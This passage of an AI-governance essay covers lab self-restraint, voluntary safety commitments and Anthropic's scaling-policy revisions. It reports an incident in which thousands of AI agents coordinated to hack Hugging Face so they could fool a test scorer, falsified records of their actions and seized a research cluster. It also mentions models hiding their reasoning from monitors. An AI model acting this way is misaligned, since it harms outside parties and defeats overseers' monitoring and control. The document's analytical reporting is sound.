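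Such rules matter because a lab could otherwise treat its internal use of models as exempt. OpenAI has applied them at least once. It later said that during a limited internal trial, a model designed to work for long periods kept looking for ways past its restrictions, whereas earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI cut off access, added tests, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and then restored the model with restricted access. Its staff temporarily lost a powerful tool, which a lab interested only in its private lead would have tried hard to avoid.

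But OpenAI's own employees carry out most of these checks, and its board's safety committee oversees them. A lab that had decided to race could loosen the same rules without any customer noticing. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as a product also doesn't show whether researchers stopped using it.

### The argument over internal-only models

By November 2026, people familiar with the discussions had told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. An Anthropic mathematician had used one of them, a research version of Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Employees and outside researchers were debating whether the labs should keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them.

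Keeping models internal makes misuse easier to prevent, because criminals don't have access to them and a company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than a billion users. Some also think the labs could limit the financial loss by selling products built with the models, for example in science, mathematics and business services.

Under that plan, a lab could earn substantial revenue from models it withheld, so it would have less commercial reason to release one too early. But it would also have less reason ever to share its most powerful technology, and outside researchers would lose the chance to find faults in it. Employees who already fear that executives will choose profits over safety would have to rely on those executives even more.

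Anthropic's spokesperson wrote, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models as well as what it releases. This is right, if incomplete, because withholding a model addresses the danger from users but not the danger from the model itself.

The private lead may also be smaller than it looks. A pivotal act depends on a lab's lead over the next developer, which can be much smaller than its lead over the best public model. If Anthropic and OpenAI both have hidden systems of similar strength, neither could count on stopping the other. Secrecy makes this worse, since a lab could act because it wrongly believed no other developer was close.

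### The attack on Hugging Face

The July incident supports Anthropic's statement, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind it. The incident is also directly relevant to whether a lab could trust its strongest system with a decisive task.

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, to investigate, and they spent six days at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill and meant each to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them came to share an improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files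 on it in under a week.

About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it into passing them. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined anyway. One agent handed out hundreds of jobs to others, and some risked their own scores to gather information for the group.

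The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. The investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so all this effort was pointless.

OpenAI's own account shows how slowly people noticed what the agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, as well as some forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand the significance of this. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July, OpenAI's security staff received the alert that led them to the cause. By then, agents had gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

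OpenAI chose the dates the independent investigation covered and could remove confidential material, although the investigators were satisfied that they had disclosed any omission important to their conclusions. There was so much text that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. They did not examine the earlier episodes in training or the later break-in at OpenAI itself. Their main findings fit OpenAI's account, which they had not seen before publication.

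OpenAI says in its defence that the models were running with reduced safeguards. When it later tested a model with the instructions and tools that ChatGPT uses, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. OpenAI had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running them during the original test. The current version of the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Some agents also refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to prevent the transfer of private data.

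These points make the incident less alarming for ordinary customers, but they are much less reassuring about a pivotal act. Critch's list of ways to shut down rivals by force includes hacking their systems, and a lab that ordered its AI to do this would have to remove the refusals that normally prevent it. The lab would then be deliberately using a very capable model with reduced safeguards to attack targets outside its own network. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company while attempting an exam, even though no one had ordered them to.

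Command was also a problem. One agent hesitated because it had no authority to harm Hugging Face, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and a deadline. Under Yudkowsky's standard, an adequate project needs trustworthy command among the people in charge. A lab would also need its AI to take orders only from those people, even when thousands of copies work together and pass instructions to one another.

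There is some evidence that OpenAI found the causes of the incident and fixed them quickly. In a test modelled on the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI, which called Astra its most aligned model to date. But the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more deceptive and more inclined to go beyond what it was permitted to do. Progress on one model evidently doesn't carry over reliably to a stronger one, and a pivotal act would need a system stronger than any of these to behave well the first time.

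Monitoring may also become less dependable. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for their overseers. A monitor that would have caught the agents in July, because they plainly wrote down what they were doing, could miss a later model that hides or misstates what it is doing.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses the attack to argue for slower development and acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. OpenAI said in November that alignment alone can't yet prevent harm during research, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring at that stage. A lab carrying out a pivotal act would have to let its system out of isolation and would have very little time to correct it.

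## Voluntary commitments to governments, 2023 to 2026

A lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals, as OpenAI complained after its halts in training. A joint promise could ease this problem, because each lab would give something up only if its competitors did too. Since 2023 the leading labs have made three sets of voluntary joint promises to governments.

| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
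|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | Seven companies at first, sixteen by July 2024 | Sixteen at first, twenty by March 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| Main promises | Test models for dangers, share information, protect weights, report publicly | Publish a safety framework, and don't develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed its limits | Four layers of internal and outside checks |
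| Precision | Eight broad headings with few measurable terms | A firm deadline, but each company sets its own limits | One page, with no dates until December |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

### The eight commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September. Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen companies, which don't include xAI.

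The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, and publish what their models could and couldn't do. They said they would study AI's risks to society and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

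Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought it notable that the promises explicitly targeted frontier models. This focus also made them narrow. Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company some way behind the leaders took on very little. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) mostly fixed this by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

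A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported patchy results. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses labs' safety work, said that most companies technically met most commitments, but often weakly. OpenAI's "bug bounty", a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded flaws in the models themselves. The schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger listed in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking, a related ability.

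### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) is the fullest check on these promises. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company earned a point if material it had published itself by 31 December 2024 showed that it did what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports didn't count, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

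OpenAI did best. Its score breaks down like this:

| Commitment | Indicators met | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangers | 3 of 3 | |
| Sharing information | 4 of 4 | |
| Protecting weights | 2 of 3 | A programme to detect insider threats |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 2 of 2 | |
| Labelling AI-made content | 4 of 4 | |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | Models' limitations; their appropriate uses |
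| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | Empowered trust and safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | Helping citizens understand AI |
| Total | 25 of 30 | |

Dividing 25 by 30 gives 83%. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, while Apple came last with 13%, or four indicators. The average was about 52%. (The abstract on the publisher's site gives 52% and the one printed in the paper 54%, but the individual scores in the paper average 52.5%.)

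The seven companies that signed first scored an average of 69%, compared with less than 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, some of the apparent compliance is conduct the companies would have chosen anyway. The scores can't show whether this is true, because nobody measured the same companies before they signed.

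A more serious limit is that the study measures only what companies disclose. A company that does excellent work in private fails if it publishes nothing, while a published policy counts as success even if the staff ignore it. The companies had promised to publish evidence of what they did only in the commitment on public reporting.

The scoring can be generous, as OpenAI's full marks show. OpenAI earned both points for rewarding people who report flaws. Stein-Perlman had found months earlier that its scheme excluded flaws in its models, though OpenAI may have widened the scheme by December. It also earned every point for testing in the year when its staff had one week to check GPT-4o for catastrophic risks. Wang and colleagues deliberately credited constructive steps even where a company's other actions undercut them. Meta got its point for protecting children because it worked with two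 child-safety organisations, though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The commitment on labelling AI-made content had the highest average score, 92%, but half of the companies made no audio or image models and got most of their points because they had nothing to label. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still the highest result for any commitment.

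Some of these errors overstate compliance and others understate it, so the true level could be higher or lower than 52%. The study is better evidence of which promises companies were willing to document than of their overall compliance.

### Seoul and the February 2025 deadline

In May 2024 sixteen companies from several continents signed a more demanding set of promises at an AI summit in Seoul. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework that set thresholds for intolerable risk and described how the company would stay below them. Each would also protect its unreleased model weights with robust security. The companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below their thresholds.

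That clause comes closer than anything else in the three sets to the restraint that a pivotal act would require. It applies to development as well as release, so a lab couldn't satisfy it by keeping a dangerous model for its own researchers. But each company chooses its own thresholds, tests its own models and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) quotes the transparency clause, which also lets companies withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. Under the clause, they should still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

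The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by March. Ten were original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined after the summit. By that count, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were late, as were the later signatories MiniMax and 01.AI. Because the count was made in March, it can't rule out that one of the twelve was also a few weeks late. xAI had published only a draft and issued its finished policy in August.

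All the frontier labs produced a document at about the right time, and most of the latecomers were well behind schedule. This is the best result for any of the joint promises. The promise had a date, and anyone could check whether a document existed, both of which helped.

Following a safety policy is harder than publishing one. xAI released a coding model that exceeded the dishonesty limit in xAI's new policy, then argued that the result didn't matter. Before the Seoul summit, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) included a promise to pause, which Anthropic has since removed.

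The closest thing to a test of the Seoul clause was OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found that the model had reached the top level of hacking ability in the company's scaling policy, and released it with restrictions. That is arguably what the signatories had promised to do, but OpenAI alone judged whether the safeguards were sufficient.

Defenders of voluntary promises told Transformer that such promises are quicker and more flexible than legislation, and let policymakers see a rule in action before writing it into law. California has done something like this by making the frameworks that the largest AI companies wrote voluntarily a legal duty. But companies that expect to be held to their promises have a reason to word them more vaguely, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depended on a passage that OpenAI itself called ambiguous.

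### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and six executives signed the third set of promises on 29 September 2026. Models from several labs had broken into outside systems that summer, and leading executives had called in September for AI development to slow down. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta got the idea from a conversation at a state dinner for China's president, wrote a draft and sent it round before the executives met Trump for lunch. Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

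Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control and audit that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
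3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Large banks control financial risk in much the same way. The design has two strengths: it covers training, so a lab can't exempt a model by never releasing it, and it gives safety staff a way to bypass the executives, which some labs evidently need. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal warnings months before the summer's break-ins (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

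But the Accord, as reported, has no threshold at which a company must stop. A lab could build all four layers, learn that its model was dangerous, and continue training while it looked for a fix. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The board committee has no more power than the board itself. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in 2023 but could not keep him out against opposition from the staff and Microsoft. At Meta, the committee would have to overrule Zuckerberg, who holds most of the shareholder votes.

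Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The text creates no regulatory requirements, though it allows that laws may eventually make sense. Dario Amodei signed the Accord and told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the Accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

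On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that its first "action" came after one of Anthropic's models submitted visa applications during testing. By mid-October the task force was telling labs to report rogue behaviour by their models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

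The task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the first deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The commitment on boards is less firm. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says each company "will aim to have" its independent committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

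In the first week of December 2026, implementation of the Accord consisted of a schedule. None of its dates had arrived, and auditors had no deadline for finishing their work. The 2023 commitments had even less, since nobody set up a way to monitor them. Some members of the task force also have some power outside the Accord. Andrew Ferguson, one of its vice chairs, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely advertised its compliance would run some legal risk.

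### Cheap promises and costly ones

Companies mostly kept the promises that took little effort and were easy for outsiders to see. All 16 companies in the study by Wang and colleagues reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models. All 16 also belonged to a forum for sharing safety information, a promise they could keep by joining a single government-run consortium.

Far fewer companies met the harder demands in the same commitment on information sharing. Only seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably passed on information about risks, and only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. These two were also the only companies that showed they had tested for every kind of danger the commitments list. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority. Companies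 scored an average of 34% on rewards for reporting flaws, and half scored zero.

The study can't show whether companies break promises when nobody can check them, because a promise that is hard to check scores badly under its method even if companies keep it.

Promises give better evidence when they are burdensome to keep and outsiders can see whether they were kept. One example is publishing a safety report on launch day, which can require delaying the launch. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's on Grok 4 both came weeks late. Bug bounties are another example. The prizes cost a large company little, but a bounty that covered jailbreaks would bring in many embarrassing faults to fix, and several companies excluded jailbreaks from their schemes. In both cases the companies could say they had kept their promise in some form, but they had avoided much of the burden.

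Bad drafting may explain some of this. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody knows what would count as "advancing privacy", and they recommend promises that are precise, suited to each company's business and publicly verifiable. Seoul's deadline supports this advice, since the frontier labs responded well to a clear task with a date. Better drafting would help most where companies are willing but unsure what to do. It would help much less where keeping the promise means losing customers to a rival, because a company would lose more business by keeping a precise promise and may refuse to sign it.

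Meeting the Accord's first deadlines won't show which of these explanations is right. Hiring an auditor and holding a board meeting cost almost nothing for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the White House will notice if one of the six fails to do so. Compliance in January would therefore be weak evidence of coordination. It would be much stronger evidence if a lab stopped a training run after an auditor found a serious fault, while its competitors continued.

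The promises that would matter most to a pivotal act, or to an agreement that made one unnecessary, demand a lot of a lab and are hard to check. A lab would have to stop strengthening its best system, perhaps for years, and rivals would need to know that it wasn't training in secret. No company has made a government such a promise with a way to verify it. The Accord could supply part of the means, because an outside auditor who sees training could notice a secret run. Such an auditor would also make a secret pivotal act harder to prepare, if they had full access and were free to report what they saw.

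### Weight security and the lead

The sixteen companies in the study scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. They could earn one point each for cybersecurity around the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access them. Eleven companies earned no points, and none earned all three. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two. Google and Amazon, the only others to score, must have earned one each.

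Those figures make the frontier labs look worse than they were. Several of the companies at zero, such as Apple and Salesforce, were not competing to build the most capable models, and Meta was publishing the weights of its best models for anyone to download. Secrecy is also sensible here, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because a full description of a lab's defences would help a thief. But each of the three indicators was achievable for at least one company, so the others could probably have said more without giving much away.

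Unlike most safety measures, weight security also serves a lab's commercial interest. This is a reason to think the labs' real security is better than their public record suggests, though not necessarily good enough to stop a foreign intelligence service.

A pivotal act would require security that good for a long time. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab has a 3% chance each month of losing sole possession of its weights. Its chance of still having sole possession would be about 91% after three months and about 48% after two years. Three months and two years are the two ends of Yudkowsky's estimate of how long a lead might last. The longer a lab spends making its system safe, the better its security has to be, so a lab that doubts its security has a reason to hurry.

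The indicator on insider threats may matter most here. The staff of a lab preparing to act against its rivals would have unusually strong motives to steal or leak, as Critch warned. In 2024 Anthropic was the only one of the sixteen companies to disclose a programme for detecting such threats. The Seoul signatories promised to secure unreleased weights, but the Accord puts much more emphasis on controlling what models do than on who might steal them. The two problems have begun to overlap. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents took full control of one of its research clusters, and a programme designed to watch employees might not have noticed them.

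## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its removal

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. No law required this, and the promise didn't depend on how other labs behaved. Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026. It now promises to delay for safety only under certain conditions, mainly that it is clearly ahead of everyone else.

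### How the 2023 policy worked

The RSP, Anthropic's scaling policy, was based on if-then rules. If a model reached a stated level of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to introduce a matching set of safeguards against misuse and theft. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of the time and ASL-3 to more dangerous ones. When it announced the policy's replacement, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined and had hoped to fill them in as it learned more.

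The rules worked roughly like this:

1. Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities every three months, or sooner if effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. It aimed for a buffer, so that the tests would give warning while a model still had to grow about sixfold to become dangerous.
3. When the tests gave that warning, Anthropic had to get the next set of safeguards ready.
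4. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, it had to stop.

*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit*, a forum thread about the policy, quotes the 2023 wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety work can't keep up. The pause covered training as well as release, as the later Seoul promise did.

Anthropic knew it might be unable to meet the highest levels by itself. It hoped that by the time it reached them, the world would see the danger and governments would help. It also hoped other labs would copy the policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt similar frameworks within months. Anthropic therefore made the promise partly in the hope that it would never have to pause alone for long.

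The 2023 text also had an emergency exception. Anthropic could envisage loosening its restrictions substantially if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, were scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help in the defence. It would do so only in consultation with governments. The exception allowed for a situation in which stopping someone else mattered more than Anthropic's own caution, though it didn't describe any action against the bad actor.

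### Revisions up to May 2025

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) makes it possible to follow the rules from one version to the next.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | The original policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Tests at least every six months instead of every three; fewer fixed test methods; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
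| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | A complete rewrite, without the unconditional pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | A clearer research threshold; a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
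| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | A new definition of the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | A narrower reading of the research threshold; fully unredacted risk reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current when it updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

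Version 2.0 kept the promise to halt. Anthropic also admitted some small breaches, including a round of tests that finished three days late, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and a better way of tracking whether it followed them. It defended the longer interval between tests by saying that quarterly testing had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of better methods. This is plausible, and the disclosure of a three-day delay suggests that Anthropic wasn't trying to hide its failings.

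The timing of the two revisions of spring 2025 makes them harder to judge. Anthropic had been committed to defining the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, so an ASL-3 model would have required finished tests for ASL-4. Version 2.1 removed that commitment on 31 March. The commitment would have applied about two months later, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May.

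Version 2.2 then narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. From 14 May it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insider or any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the threat from biological weapons came from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, which was easier to do with a clever prompt than by stealing the weights. Because few employees could steal the weights, it thought they added little to the risk. It also argued that the main danger from AI that automates research was sabotage by the AI itself.

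The argument about biological weapons is reasonable in itself. But Anthropic could have made it a year earlier, and a lab invites suspicion when it relaxes a standard days before having to meet it. The change matters more for a pivotal act than for biological weapons, because a lab's own skilled employees are the people best placed to steal its decisive advantage.

Still, the 2023 rules did lead Anthropic to build classifiers to meet the ASL-3 standard. These programs check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. Anthropic activated them without being sure that its model had crossed the threshold, and later described the costs as reasonable. This is good evidence that a scaling policy can produce restraint when the costs are moderate.

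### Version 3.0 and Anthropic's reasons

By early 2026 Anthropic was approaching another threshold, for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a misaligned model. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

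Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarised the old commitment as not training or deploying models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead has two columns, one for what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the recommendations in the second column that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

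For AI that automates research, Anthropic recommends much more to the industry than it plans to do itself. It plans to log all its critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour in the logs, and pay for ambitious security research. It recommends that developers argue convincingly that not even a leading state could steal the weights and use them to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends that they restrict their own insiders, including the chief executive, so that none of them could cause a catastrophe with the lab's internal tools. These restrictions on insiders would be a serious obstacle to a unilateral pivotal act, but Anthropic hasn't promised to adopt them.

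One of the three reasons Anthropic gave for the change is that its thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that a model would help anyone build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous too. Such trials also take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

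The old policy worked inside the company despite the ambiguity, because Anthropic applied the safeguards when in doubt. But the ambiguity hurt Anthropic's hopes of persuading governments and rivals, since it never had a clear case of a model crossing a threshold to show them. That is a good reason to write better tests, but a weaker one to drop the halt, which would have been most useful when nobody could tell whether a model was safe.

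Anthropic's second reason was that governments had done little. It said that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that discussions about safety had made no meaningful progress at the federal level. This was a fair description in February 2026. The White House has since obtained a voluntary agreement from six companies, but Anthropic has not restored the promise.

The third and best reason is that some of the safeguards needed at the highest levels may be impossible for a single company. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, whose top standard for protecting model weights is meant to stop priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that standard "currently not possible" and thought that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. A company that promised to halt until it met the standard might never be able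 to resume. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose. It deserves some credit, since outsiders would have found it much harder to notice a promise made meaningless in this way than one removed openly.

All three rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic writes that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that they didn't think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

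Yet Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic removed the promise before facing pressure to break it, because it expected to be unable or unwilling to keep it.

### Critics and defenders

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the change as the end of Anthropic's commitment not to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". He reported that many people now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would much disrupt its business. Others had concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. He asked why anybody else should make this commitment if Anthropic couldn't. Some critics felt misled because Anthropic's employees had encouraged them to treat the RSP as a firm promise.

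Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might remove key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

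Karnofsky is right that the old policy allowed for an exit, but this answers only part of the complaint. Anthropic describes the previous RSP as a commitment to keep its models' risks acceptable "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". The old policy's warning also concerned a future in which rivals acted without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic dropped the commitment before declaring that this had happened.

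*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, gives a more balanced assessment. The paper presents the views of its two authors rather than the centre's. It welcomes the new documents that Anthropic must publish, although they still rely largely on the company's reports about itself. It also raises the concern that other labs will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. On balance, it favours honesty about a lab's constraints over a commitment the lab wouldn't follow.

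This is a sensible view of the policy, but it should discourage anyone hoping that labs will restrain themselves. If Anthropic would have kept the old promise, the rewrite removed real protection. If it wouldn't have, the promise was never good evidence of restraint, even though it came from the lab that had done most to present itself as careful.

The new documents have some value. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build an automated system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic set the goal and judged for itself whether it had met it, but the result suggests that a public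 target can get a lab to do safety work without a threat to stop training. Better jailbreak tests don't make Anthropic fall behind its competitors, though, so the result isn't evidence that targets can replace such a threat.

### What Anthropic still promises

An appendix to the RSP called "Commitments Related to Competitors" contains what remains of the promise to delay. It describes three scenarios. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research and development.

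**Anthropic in the lead.** If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, along the lines of its recommendations for the whole industry. It will delay development and deployment until it has one. But the promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

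A pivotal act requires a situation much like this one and, at first, much the same conduct. The plan needs a lead long enough for both the safety work and the act. Suppose Anthropic leads by four months. If it can make its model safe in three, it has a month left. If it needs a year, the promise lapses after at most four months, and Anthropic may resume development with at least eight months of safety work still to do. Yudkowsky expects alignment to be hard enough that the second case is the realistic one.

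The condition is also difficult to meet. Labs hide their best internal models, so Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence about what a competitor will soon develop. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. Anthropic alone decides whether it has a significant lead, and it would have strong commercial reasons to conclude that it doesn't.

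**Competitors have strong safety measures.** In this scenario, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic promises to match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay until it does. Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic began admitting in the autumn of 2026, could supply this evidence if every competitor let them in too.

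**General upleveling.** If a competitor has adopted a measure that reduces risk much better than Anthropic's equivalent, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to catch up but does not commit to any delay.

The most worrying case falls between these scenarios. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all close to highly capable models, and one rival is careless. Anthropic isn't bound by the first promise, because it has no clear lead, or by the second, which applies only if every competitor is careful. It would then have no duty to delay under the appendix, even though this is the kind of race that makes people want restraint.

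Some checks would remain. The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause in any circumstances, and says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals make its own contribution to the danger relatively small, it must explain this in its risk report, compare its safeguards with theirs, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the report, in addition to the usual approval by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. That would at least force the company's overseers to endorse the argument, though OpenAI's board showed in 2023 how hard it can be for directors to resist a company that wants to continue.

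### The threshold in November 2026

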